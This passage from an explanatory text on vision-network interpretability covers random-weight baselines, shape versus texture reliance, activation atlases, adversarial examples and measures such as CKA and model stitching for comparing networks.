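| 4 | 16.3% | 34.1% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 35.6% |

In the first layer, random filters give more than two thirds of the accuracy of trained ones. Zeiler and Fergus left out this baseline when they measured how well a first layer predicts the category. By the fifth layer, random weights give well under half the accuracy of trained ones. The trend with depth is probably more useful than either number, because accuracy keeps rising through the trained layers but falls after the second random layer.

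In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) saw a similar difference in language models. Sparse autoencoder features from random networks stayed tied to one or a few pieces of text at every depth, while features from trained networks became less tied to particular pieces in later layers.

One reason random weights group some photographs correctly is that a filter's output depends on brightness. Suppose the weights of a random filter add up to 0.3. On any uniform patch of brightness *x*, the filter outputs 0.3*x*, so its average activation is higher for photographs with large bright areas. Two snowy scenes will then have similar activations, and if both contain huskies, the pair counts as a success in the neighbour test.

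Researchers have argued for years about how much of the match between networks and the brain comes from architecture rather than learned weights. To measure the match, they test whether pairs of images that produce similar activations in a network also produce similar responses in the visual cortex. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, concluded that architecture contributes more to the match than learned weights do. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner reported in 2025 that untrained convolutional networks can rival trained ones as models of V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex.

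The effect of training seems to depend greatly on the stage of vision. Mehta and Bonner found that training made little difference to the match with early visual areas, and an untrained network matched macaque V1 best. Trained networks did much better in the higher areas, which are more relevant to categories. But networks trained on classes derived from raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, matched the higher areas worse than an untrained network did.

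Even when an untrained network matches brain activity better than a trained one, the result may mean very little. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared a small trained network with an untrained copy, using brain scans of three people. The untrained copy's distances had a correlation of 0.053 with those in V1, against 0.022 for the trained network. But image brightness alone reached 0.054, and the trained network's disadvantage disappeared when it received images at its training resolution.

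That brightness measurement is a pixel baseline, which any neighbour test should have. The simplest version finds neighbours using raw pixels and counts how many share the query's class. Leutenegger took a more careful approach, ranking all pairs of images by pixel distance, removing whatever this ranking could predict in the network's and the brain's distances, and correlating what was left. This can't remove every simple visual similarity, because shifting a striped pattern by one stripe changes its pixels completely but leaves an average of edge activations the same.

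### Shared backgrounds and framing

A trained network could pass all of these controls by recognising the setting. Huskies often appear in snow, and ships on water. Comparison with an untrained network won't reveal this reliance on setting, because a network needs training to recognise many settings. Similar activations across labels don't rule it out either, because Eskimo dogs also appear in snow. The early split that Filus and Żarski found between animals and man-made things could partly reflect whether the photographs were taken outdoors or indoors.

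Instance discrimination may encourage networks to use the background, since that is often the easiest way to tell one photograph of a whippet from another. Wu and colleagues tested networks trained only on ImageNet by running the neighbour vote on Places, which has 205 kinds of scene. ResNet-50 was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a network with random weights. This is good evidence that the vectors represent something general. It also means that they contain a lot of information about settings, although some scenes can be identified by their objects, such as a bedroom by its bed.

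Testing whether similar activations come from the object or its background requires pictures in which the two conflict. For example, the query could be a husky on snow, and the two candidates a husky on a sofa and a teapot on snow. If the activations for the husky on the sofa are usually closer to the query's, the background can't be the main cause of the similarity. The teapot should be about the same size as the husky and in the same part of the frame, or the effect of background will be mixed with the effect of framing.

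An easier control is to cover the object in every photograph and run the neighbour test again. If many neighbours still share the query's class, the surroundings alone can produce some of the original result. The cover has to be a plain rectangle of a fixed size, because one that follows the object's outline would reveal its shape. Even if the background doesn't matter, the object's texture or shape might be responsible, and distinguishing between those takes other experiments.

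### Distances that depend on very little

A layer may have 2,048 neurons while most of the distance between two images comes from a single property. The overall strength of the response is the usual suspect. For two vectors with lengths *m* and *n* and an angle θ between them, the squared distance is

d² = (m − n)² + 2mn(1 − cos θ)

The squared distance between two activation vectors is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared difference between their lengths, and the second is twice the product of their lengths multiplied by one minus their cosine similarity. The first part depends only on the strength of the activations, while the second also depends on their pattern. If the lengths are 5 and 10 and the cosine similarity is 0.9, the first part is 25 and the second is 10, so the difference in strength accounts for 71% of the squared distance. If high-contrast photographs produce stronger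 responses, a photograph's nearest neighbours will tend to have similar contrast.

Correlation, which many brain comparisons use, ignores overall strength but can still mislead when neurons have different average activations. Suppose three neurons have average activations of 10, 2 and 6. One image gives (11, 1, 6) and another gives (9, 3, 6), so they differ from the average in opposite directions. Yet the correlation between the two vectors is exactly 1, because both mostly reflect the neurons' averages. If we subtract the averages first, we get (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the correlation becomes −1.

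Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced the advantage of untrained networks to this kind of choice. In scans of eight people, the untrained network scored 0.116 higher than the trained one when the analysis left in the averages of the network's neurons and the brain measurements. The strength of the response to each image then dominated both sets of distances. Once Leutenegger removed the differences in strength, the untrained network scored 0.009 lower. With the standard processing of those scans, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network.

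For the earlier scans of three people, 5 of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one, and 14 didn't distinguish between them. Anyone who had run only one analysis could have reported any of these outcomes. Leutenegger also used fitted weights to predict the brain responses from the activations, which avoids relying on raw distances. With this method, the trained network did better than the untrained one in both sets of scans, but a baseline using only brightness and contrast outperformed every network.

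The results concern early layers and V1, so they don't show how much contrast affects neighbours in the last hidden layer, but the remedy is the same for any layer. Besides rescaling the neurons to equal variance, we can subtract their averages or leave out the few directions with the most variation, and check whether the neighbours change. If a result holds for only one choice of distance, it is probably due to that choice.

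### Auditing a claim about neighbours

Suppose a paper reports that, in the last hidden layer of a ResNet, 60% of a photograph's nearest neighbours share its class, and concludes that the network has learned what the categories have in common. The query and its neighbours all come from 50,000 new photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and the network labels 76% of them correctly. All these numbers are invented, as are the control results below:

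| Test | Neighbours in the query's class |
|---|---|
| Reported result | 60% |
| Photographs chosen at random | 0.1% |
| Same network with random weights | 2% |
| Raw pixels | 1% |
| Random photographs with the same predicted label as the query | 59% |
| A plain rectangle over every object | 20% |
| Every neuron rescaled to the same average and spread | 57% |

The 60% result is 600 times the chance level, which rules out only chance as an explanation. The untrained network and the pixels also do better than chance, but fall far short of 60%, so nearly all of the result depends on training. Rescaling the neurons barely changes the result, so a few neurons with large activations are unlikely to be responsible.

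The 59% is the most damaging number because it is about what we would expect if a photograph's vector revealed only the label the network gave it. The neighbours would then be random photographs with the same predicted label. The query's label has a 76% chance of being correct, and a neighbour's has about the same chance, so both would be correct about 58% of the time. Both would be wrong about 6% of the time, but the two photographs might still share a true class, as when the network calls two Eskimo dogs huskies. If a quarter of these pairs did, that would add 1.4 points, bringing the total to about 59%.

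So a network with 76% accuracy would score about 59% even if its activations contained no information beyond its own answers. The reported 60% is therefore little evidence that they contain anything more. The expected score also depends on where the neighbours come from. If they had been training photographs that the network labels almost perfectly, the expected score would be about 76%, and 60% would be surprisingly low.

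The 20% with the objects covered suggests that backgrounds may explain part of the result. Their share may not be exactly a third, because the network may use the background more when it can't see the object. The next step would be to move the objects onto new backgrounds.

The 40% of neighbours whose class differs from the query's could give the paper stronger evidence. If the query is a dog, 119 of the 999 other classes are also dog breeds, so about 12% of its mismatched neighbours would be dogs by chance. If the real figure were 90%, the network would be grouping dogs together even though its training treated all labels as equally different. However, the network would have given some of those neighbours the same label as the query, and these mistakes would explain their similar activations. The paper should therefore count only neighbours that the network labelled differently from the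 query, and compare the result with those from an untrained network and from the covered photographs.

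## Finding which image properties the network relies on

A network could label a photograph of a dog using the dog's outline, coat or colour, or the background. Vision researchers call these properties cues. Probes and neighbour tests can show that a layer's activations carry information about a cue, but to find out whether the label depends on it, we have to change the picture and run the network again.

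Experimenters have three ways to find which image properties a network relies on. They can put two cues in conflict, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant, and see which one determines the network's label. They can suppress a cue, for example by blurring away the fur, and measure how much accuracy falls. Or they can edit one object in the scene and leave the rest unchanged.

### Covering part of the picture

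The simplest edit is to cover part of the image. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the activations and the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network gave the right label for most positions of the square, but when the square covered the dog's face, the most probable label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the network was locating the object and not just using its surroundings.

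Two other photographs show that the label and the fifth-layer neuron with the strongest response can depend on different parts of the image, so it is worth watching the label too. In a picture of a car wheel, the strongest neuron responded to text on the car, but the label depended most on the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest neuron responded to faces, but the label depended on the dog.

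The published maps cover only these three photographs, so they don't show how often the background matters. Occlusion can also miss a cue that appears twice. If either of a dog's eyes is enough for the label, covering one at a time changes nothing, so neither eye would appear important on the map. Separating the effects of a Pomeranian's outline, fur and colour requires a different kind of picture.

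### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture point to different categories. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network match the layout of one photograph's activations and the overall statistics of another's. These statistics measure which neurons tend to be active together but not where, so they capture something like texture. Combining a photograph of a cat with one of elephant skin produces a cat shape covered in grey wrinkles. A ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%.

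The full set had 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories. The researchers built them only from objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

| | Chose the shape's category | Chose the texture's category |
|---|---|---|
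| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out every response that matched neither category, and there were a lot of those from both people and networks.

The researchers had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but they had never seen a drawing in training, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. Conflict images look more like photographs, so unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the networks' results on them.

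To find out where the preference for texture comes from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, chose the shape's category 81% of the time on the conflict images, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Since the architecture was the same, the preference must depend largely on the training pictures.

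The results on ordinary photographs suggest that ImageNet training favours texture because texture helps identify the category. The network trained on stylized pictures, which learned to ignore texture, got 60.2% of ImageNet photographs right, against 76.1% for the standard one. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet gave 76.7%, so learning more about shape didn't have to reduce accuracy.

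### Classifying from small patches alone

How much of ImageNet can a network solve without ever seeing a whole object? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured this with networks they call BagNets. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace many of the 3 × 3 filters, so that no neuron's receptive field grows beyond a small square. The network computes an activation vector *hₚ* for each patch *p*, turns it into a score for every class, and averages the scores over all *N* patches:

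sⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ (wⱼ · hₚ + bⱼ)

A BagNet averages the evidence from image patches without regard to their position, so it can't use their arrangement. Five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle, because it can't detect whether there is a frame between them.

A BagNet using patches of 17 × 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image's area, reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, roughly the same as AlexNet. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets did far worse when Geirhos and colleagues trained them on Stylized-ImageNet. A version with 9 × 9 patches scored 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet and 70.0% on ImageNet, which is good evidence that stylizing the images removes most of the useful local detail.

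Because each patch contributes separately to the score, we can see which patches a BagNet uses. For the tench, a large fish, the most informative patches often show fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. The network relies on printed text to recognize book jackets, which leads it to confuse them with T-shirts and websites. It recognizes grooms by the place where a suit meets a neck, which also appears in many other classes.

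BagNets reach high accuracy on ImageNet from small image patches alone, but ordinary networks may not work this way. To look for similarities, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that keep the local patterns but lose the overall layout. People found many of the results hard to recognise, while VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

They also masked several parts of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the combined effect if the parts are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they nearly added up for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so they are less like BagNets. For example, InceptionV1's dog-head circuit detects which side of the neck the head is on, an arrangement that a BagNet misses.

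A 33-pixel patch in a BagNet can contain a flamingo's entire beak, including its shape. Researchers call the contours of such parts local shape, and the outline and arrangement of the whole object global shape. BagNets can use local shape and texture but not global shape, so their success doesn't show whether texture or local shape matters more.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues replied to the 2018 paper in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that conflict images do not measure which cues a network relies on. When two cues disagree, the label follows whichever is stronger in that picture, but the network might still depend on the other cue for ordinary photographs, where the two agree.

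A network can prefer texture when texture and shape conflict, yet rely more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gets 1 point of evidence for a category from shape and 1.5 points from texture, but only half of all photographs have a clear texture. Conflict images all have a clear texture, so the network always labels them by texture. On ordinary photographs, removing the texture doesn't reduce accuracy, because shape alone still gives the right answer, but removing the shape leaves half of the photographs with no evidence.

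Burgert and colleagues also object to the design of the 2018 experiment. The texture in the images often keeps colours and bits of contour from its source. It fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

Their alternative is to suppress one cue in ordinary photographs. For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges. For colour, they converted the picture to grey. For shape, they cut it into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the global shape but leaves large pieces, while a 6 × 6 grid also cuts through eyes and wheels. They then calculated

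relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50's relative accuracy averaged 0.62 with texture suppressed and 0.24 with local shape suppressed. The network's original accuracy was 74%, so those scores correspond to accuracies of about 46% and 18%. It relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, which makes sense because they have repeating surfaces.

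The researchers also tested twenty people and a range of networks on 16 broad categories, this time with written names as buttons. These are some of the relative accuracies:

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
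| CLIP vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

People performed almost as well when the experimenters suppressed either global shape or texture, although in 2018 they had followed shape 96% of the time. We would expect this if people have several good cues and can manage without any one of them. The result also confirms that people can prefer a cue without relying on it.

The two ResNet-50s differ only in how they were trained, but when local shape is suppressed, one keeps more than twice as much accuracy as the other. The 2018 and 2025 papers both report that the architecture doesn't determine which cues a network uses, despite their opposite titles.

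These results also conflict less about shape than they seem to. A 6 × 6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch fits inside each piece in only five positions across and five down, so only about 2% of the patches that a BagNet examines would stay intact after the shuffle. Shuffling could therefore badly disrupt even a network that ignores arrangement completely. The 0.24 is evidence that ResNet-50 needs intact detail at this scale, but not that it recognises a dog by its outline.

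### Whether the suppressions are equally strong

Comparing 0.62 with 0.24 is fair only if the filter and the shuffle remove equal shares of the image properties they target. Burgert and colleagues' checks raise some doubt about this, because the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail in place by two measures, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 15 to 21% of the edge structure.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described 800 photographs from 16 categories with hand-designed measurements of coarse and fine patterns, and found the combinations that best separate the categories. Then they calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, before and after each alteration:

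damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

Damage is the fraction by which *J* falls, so a fall from 4 to 3 is a damage of 0.25. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which smooths everything evenly. They suppressed shape by warping the image as if it were printed on rubber, because shuffling pieces of the image creates artificial edges between them. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture after all.

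The matching may not explain the reversal, though. At the settings chosen for a preliminary test, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur and report patterns similar to those from the bilateral filter, so the change from shuffling to warping probably matters a good deal, because warping leaves an eye recognisable while shuffling can destroy it by cutting through the middle.

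The damage scale may also overstate the damage from warping, because it measures where each pattern lies in the image and warping moves the patterns. If so, the comparison is between a mild warp and a strong blur. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations and measurements they chose.

Blurring erases small parts such as eyes along with the fur around them, and shuffling cuts through both, so neither method cleanly separates local shape from texture. The two studies therefore agree that convolutional networks need small-scale detail, and differ mostly in whether they call it texture or local shape.

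Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the conflict images and found that people often can't tell what the textures are. On a measure where 1 means everyone gives the same answer and 0 means people agree no more than by chance, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the 2018 images but only 0.29 for the textures.

Kim and colleagues also criticise how the 2018 test reports its results, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape preference as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The measured preference also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could choose any of the 1,000 labels, they named the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%, so texture made up 84% of the matching answers. When only the test's own categories counted, they named the shape in 20%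 and the texture in 30%, and texture's share was 60%.

Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate pictures. Ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberry and brain coral, test texture. For each picture, they find the rank *r* of the correct label among all the network's labels. They then average 1/*r* over the shape pictures and over the texture pictures. For example, three pictures with ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. Texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of the two averages. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images.

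Kim and colleagues picked classes and pictures so that both cues would be easy to recognise, which makes a value near 0.5 less surprising. The score compares how well a network recognises clocks by their shape with how well it recognises strawberries by their surface, and a different choice of classes could raise or lower it. The score is more useful for comparing networks. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to recognise both shapes and textures better.

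### Photographs, drawings and sketches

A line drawing removes nearly all the texture but keeps the contours, so it can test how well a network recognizes objects by shape. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) had an artist draw 42 objects twice, once as a careful line drawing and once as a loose sketch with distorted proportions. People named 97% of the photographs, 96% of the drawings and 90% of the sketches correctly. VGG-16 classified 79%, 14% and 2% correctly.

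To find where in the network the problem with drawings arises, the researchers calculated how different each layer's activations were for all 861 pairs of photographed objects, did the same for the drawings, and correlated the two lists. The correlation is high if the pairs rank similarly in both lists, for example if a cat is closer to a dog than to a hammer in each. It can be high even when the activations for every drawing are far from those for every photograph.

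The correlation between photographs and drawings was low for raw pixels, rose through the early layers, and was high at the fourth of VGG-16's five pooling layers. After that it dropped sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches followed the same pattern but was lower, and it was close to zero by the last hidden layer.

An untrained VGG-16 showed much of the same rise in correlation, so the architecture explains part of it. But its correlation stayed high in the late layers. The trained network's drop there therefore comes from training, which used only photographs.

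The late layers retain some information about the objects in drawings, since a linear probe trained on drawings could separate natural objects from man-made ones. A probe trained on photographs failed on drawings, so the late layers seem to represent this distinction differently for the two kinds of picture. This would explain why the final weights, which are adapted to photographs, mislabel drawings.

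The standard network struggles with drawings partly because it relies on texture. A VGG-16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet recognised 50% of the drawings and did as well on photographs as the standard network. Its late layers also preserved more of the similarity between drawings and photographs.

*The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks* (Singer, Seeliger and Hebart, 2020), an earlier report of the same project, describes a more direct test. The researchers froze the network up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained only the later layers, using about 50 drawings for each ImageNet class. The network then recognised drawings about as well as photographs, but it still recognised sketches poorly.

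So features learned from photographs in the early and middle layers are good enough for recognising careful drawings. It is less clear how much it matters that these features were learned, because the retrained part includes three convolutional layers as well as the fully connected ones, and could account for much of the performance by itself. Repeating the retraining on top of random early layers would show how much the learned ones add. The results on sketches suggest that these features may not be enough for recognising looser drawings, however well the later layers use them, although the retraining set may have contained too few such drawings.

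### Adding noodles to a frying pan

Texture and shape are properties of the object itself, but photographs of woks often contain food too. Testing every object that might appear with a wok would take too long, so it helps to have a way to guess which ones the network relies on.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found candidate properties by mapping the activations of InceptionV1. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activation vector at a random position in each. A program then laid the vectors out on a flat map, placing similar ones close together. The researchers drew a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated an optimised image for each average. They also estimated how much each average raises or lowers every class score.

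A map of what separates the classes "frying pan" and "wok" showed something like noodles on the wok side. When the researchers pasted a picture of noodles into the corner of frying-pan photographs, they fooled the network 45% of the time, according to OpenAI's announcement of the mapping method.

The optimised images only suggested the guess, which was then tested with pictures of real noodles. This matters because optimised images can mislead, as the work on manipulated networks showed. For each class comparison, Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when the experimenters could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that it wasn't working just by hiding part of the object.

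The success rate depends on how close the two classes' scores were before the noodles were added. Suppose a photograph scores 5.0 for frying pan and 4.2 for wok, and noodles add 0.3 and 1.3. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so the label changes. If the wok score had started at 3.9, the same noodles would not have changed the label. Frying pans and woks look alike, so a modest effect will often be enough to change the label, and a 45% success rate doesn't mean that noodles account for 45% of what the network uses to recognize woks. The change in the difference between the two scores would better measure the noodles' influence.

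The noodles worked because of what appears together in photographs, but other patches worked because the network responds similarly to different things. Adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark". Sharks rarely appear with baseballs, but the red stitching apparently activates the same detector as a shark's teeth and pink mouth. With a larger baseball, the label became "baseball". Neuron 4e:55 similarly responds to both a cat's face and the front of a car.

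The researchers tested a single network and chose the comparisons and patches by hand, and they say that many comparisons don't reveal anything of this kind. The test can show that a particular companion object matters, but not how often labels depend on companion objects.

### Patterns that people cannot see

People can name all the cues described so far, but networks also respond to changes that people don't notice. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet the network labels it differently.

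Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a class score were a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 0.01 would typically move the score by about 0.004, but choosing each change to match the sign of its weight would raise the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. Real networks aren't weighted sums of pixels, but the derivatives used to produce optimised images also show which way to change each pixel.

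In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that this has to do with what dogs and cats look like and is not just a quirk of the arithmetic. They took training photographs, chose a new class for each at random, and altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained network gave it that class. They then labelled the altered photograph with the new class. To a person, the resulting training set is nonsense, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs.

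A new network trained only on this set classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. It couldn't have learned to do this from the visible content of the training pictures, because the new labels were chosen without regard to that content. The imperceptible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of those classes. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they predict the label but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

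Fine patterns that people can't see complicate the debate about texture and shape. Blurring a photograph to remove its texture also removes any such patterns, so the drop in accuracy could come from losing either.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist imperceptible changes, should make it depend less on patterns that people can't see. Kim and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's preference for shape on the 2018 conflict images more than methods designed to encourage shape did, but made no significant difference on their own pictures. They attribute the increase to a flaw in the conflict images, since a network can learn to resist tiny changes without learning about shape. But they judged both tests partly by whether the results matched such expectations, and a network that can no longer use fine patterns might well use larger ones instead. Comparing how much accuracy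 networks with and without adversarial training lose on equally blurred photographs would help show how much of the usual loss comes from patterns that people never see.

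## Comparing one network with others and with people

Most of the evidence so far comes from studying one network at a time. If networks that start from different random weights end up with the same features, those features must come from something the networks share, such as the photographs, the labels or the training method. Olah and colleagues use "universality" for the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. For example, high-low frequency detectors recur in several networks, and so do the circuits behind them.

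Comparing networks is difficult because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Reordering them, and the next layer's weights to match, doesn't change the labels the network assigns, so there is no reason to expect the thirtieth neuron in one network to correspond to the thirtieth in another. Researchers have to decide what counts as a match, and different definitions give different answers.

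### Matching neurons

The most direct way to compare two networks is to match their neurons individually. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks much like AlexNet, starting from different random weights. They matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations on the ImageNet validation images had the highest correlation with its own.

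In the first layer, the best pairs of neurons had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so many detectors recur almost exactly while others appear in only one network. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. When the researchers allowed each neuron only one partner, some pairs became much worse. They suggest that one network might use six neurons for faces and another five, leaving the sixth with an unrelated partner.

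Matching individual neurons by correlation can miss a feature that one network represents in a single neuron and the other divides between several. Suppose network A has neurons that measure *x* and *y*, which vary independently and by the same amount, while network B has neurons that measure (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2. Both networks carry the same information, but no neuron in A has a correlation above about 0.71 with any neuron in B. Li and colleagues found signs of this in real networks, where small groups of neurons covered the same directions in activation space although the individual neurons differed.

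### Comparing similarity matrices

We can avoid matching neurons by comparing how each network relates the images to one another. A representational similarity matrix is a table with a row and a column for every image, and each entry measures how similar the activations for two images are. Neuroscientists have used such tables to compare brain areas, people and species. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) applied the idea to pairs of neural networks.

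This example uses two invented networks, one with a single neuron and one with two. Each neuron's average is subtracted from its activations, so some are negative.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Whippet | 1 | (1, −1) |
| Teapot | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Bridge | −1 | (−1, 1) |

Both networks separate animals from man-made things, and B also separates the outdoor pictures (husky and bridge) from the indoor ones. If we measure similarity by multiplying matching activations and adding the results, the similarity between the husky and the whippet is 1 in A but 0 in B.

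The usual way to compare two of these matrices is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The result is the cosine between the two similarity matrices when each is written as one long list of numbers. In the example, it is 16 / (4 × 5.66), or 0.71. CKA doesn't change if we reorder the neurons, rotate the activation space or multiply all of a network's activations by the same number, so it would give the networks with *x* and *y* a score of 1.

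A more permissive measure would also be unaffected by any stretching of the activation space that a later layer could undo. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, such a measure gives the same score whatever the activations are, apart from degenerate cases.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on ten networks with the same architecture but different random starts. CKA rated a layer as most similar to the corresponding layer of another network in 99.3% of cases. The figure was 45.4% for linear regression, which predicts one network's activations from the other's, and at most 15.1% for the older measures based on canonical correlation.

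The early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 were similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but the later layers weren't. Both groups of trained networks were much less similar to untrained networks. In the last hidden layer, two networks trained on CIFAR-10 shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Neural collapse would produce roughly this result, so the similarity in this layer may reflect the labels more than anything the networks learned about the images.

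### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) froze two trained networks, then connected the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a single trainable layer. In convolutional networks, this layer computes weighted sums of the neurons' activations at each position. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers.

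The penalty was up to 3 percentage points when the joined networks differed only in their random starting weights, and up to 5 points when one was trained with labels and the other without. Untrained early layers gave a high penalty, particularly when they replaced many layers, so the connecting layer can't be the main reason the other penalties were low.

CKA often gave less consistent results. For networks trained with and without labels, it varied from 0.35 to 0.9. This may be partly because CKA counts everything in a layer, including activations the rest of the network never uses. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 neurons that output random noise. These would lower the CKA, but a stitching layer could give them all a weight of zero.

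### Same score, different computation

The two invented networks also show how CKA can be too high. If we divide the activations of B's outdoor neuron by ten, the CKA rises from 0.71 to 0.99995. A linear probe could still use that neuron to separate indoor from outdoor pictures perfectly, which no probe could do with network A. According to Davari, Horoi and colleagues' *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* found the same weakness in real networks. Removing the directions in which activations varied little barely affected CKA, even when it made probes significantly less accurate.

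CKA can also be too low. Suppose we run network A on 10,000 images, half of them animals, and make a copy with one extra neuron. This neuron outputs a huge number for one husky photograph and zero for every other image, and the next layer ignores it. The two networks give identical labels, but their CKA approaches 1/9,999 as that number grows. Davari and colleagues proved more generally that moving any subset of the images far enough lowers the score. They also altered real networks to raise or lower their CKA substantially without much change in their outputs.

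In published comparisons, very large networks appeared to have many late layers that were nearly alike, but Nguyen and colleagues later traced this to a small number of dominant images. Measured similarity can also depend on the dataset. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), whether two networks' similarity on one dataset carries over to another depends more on what they were trained to do than on their architecture or size.

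A perfect score on every measure wouldn't show that two networks work in the same way. If one network detects dogs by their fur and another by the shape of their ears, the two detectors will have almost the same activations on ordinary photographs. The neurons and similarity matrices will match, and a stitching layer can connect the fur detector to the later layers that used the ear detector.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) therefore adds test images that one network represents in the same way as the originals, even though the pixels differ. These can show whether the second network ignores the same differences. With these images, CKA and stitching can disagree considerably.

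### Why first layers agree

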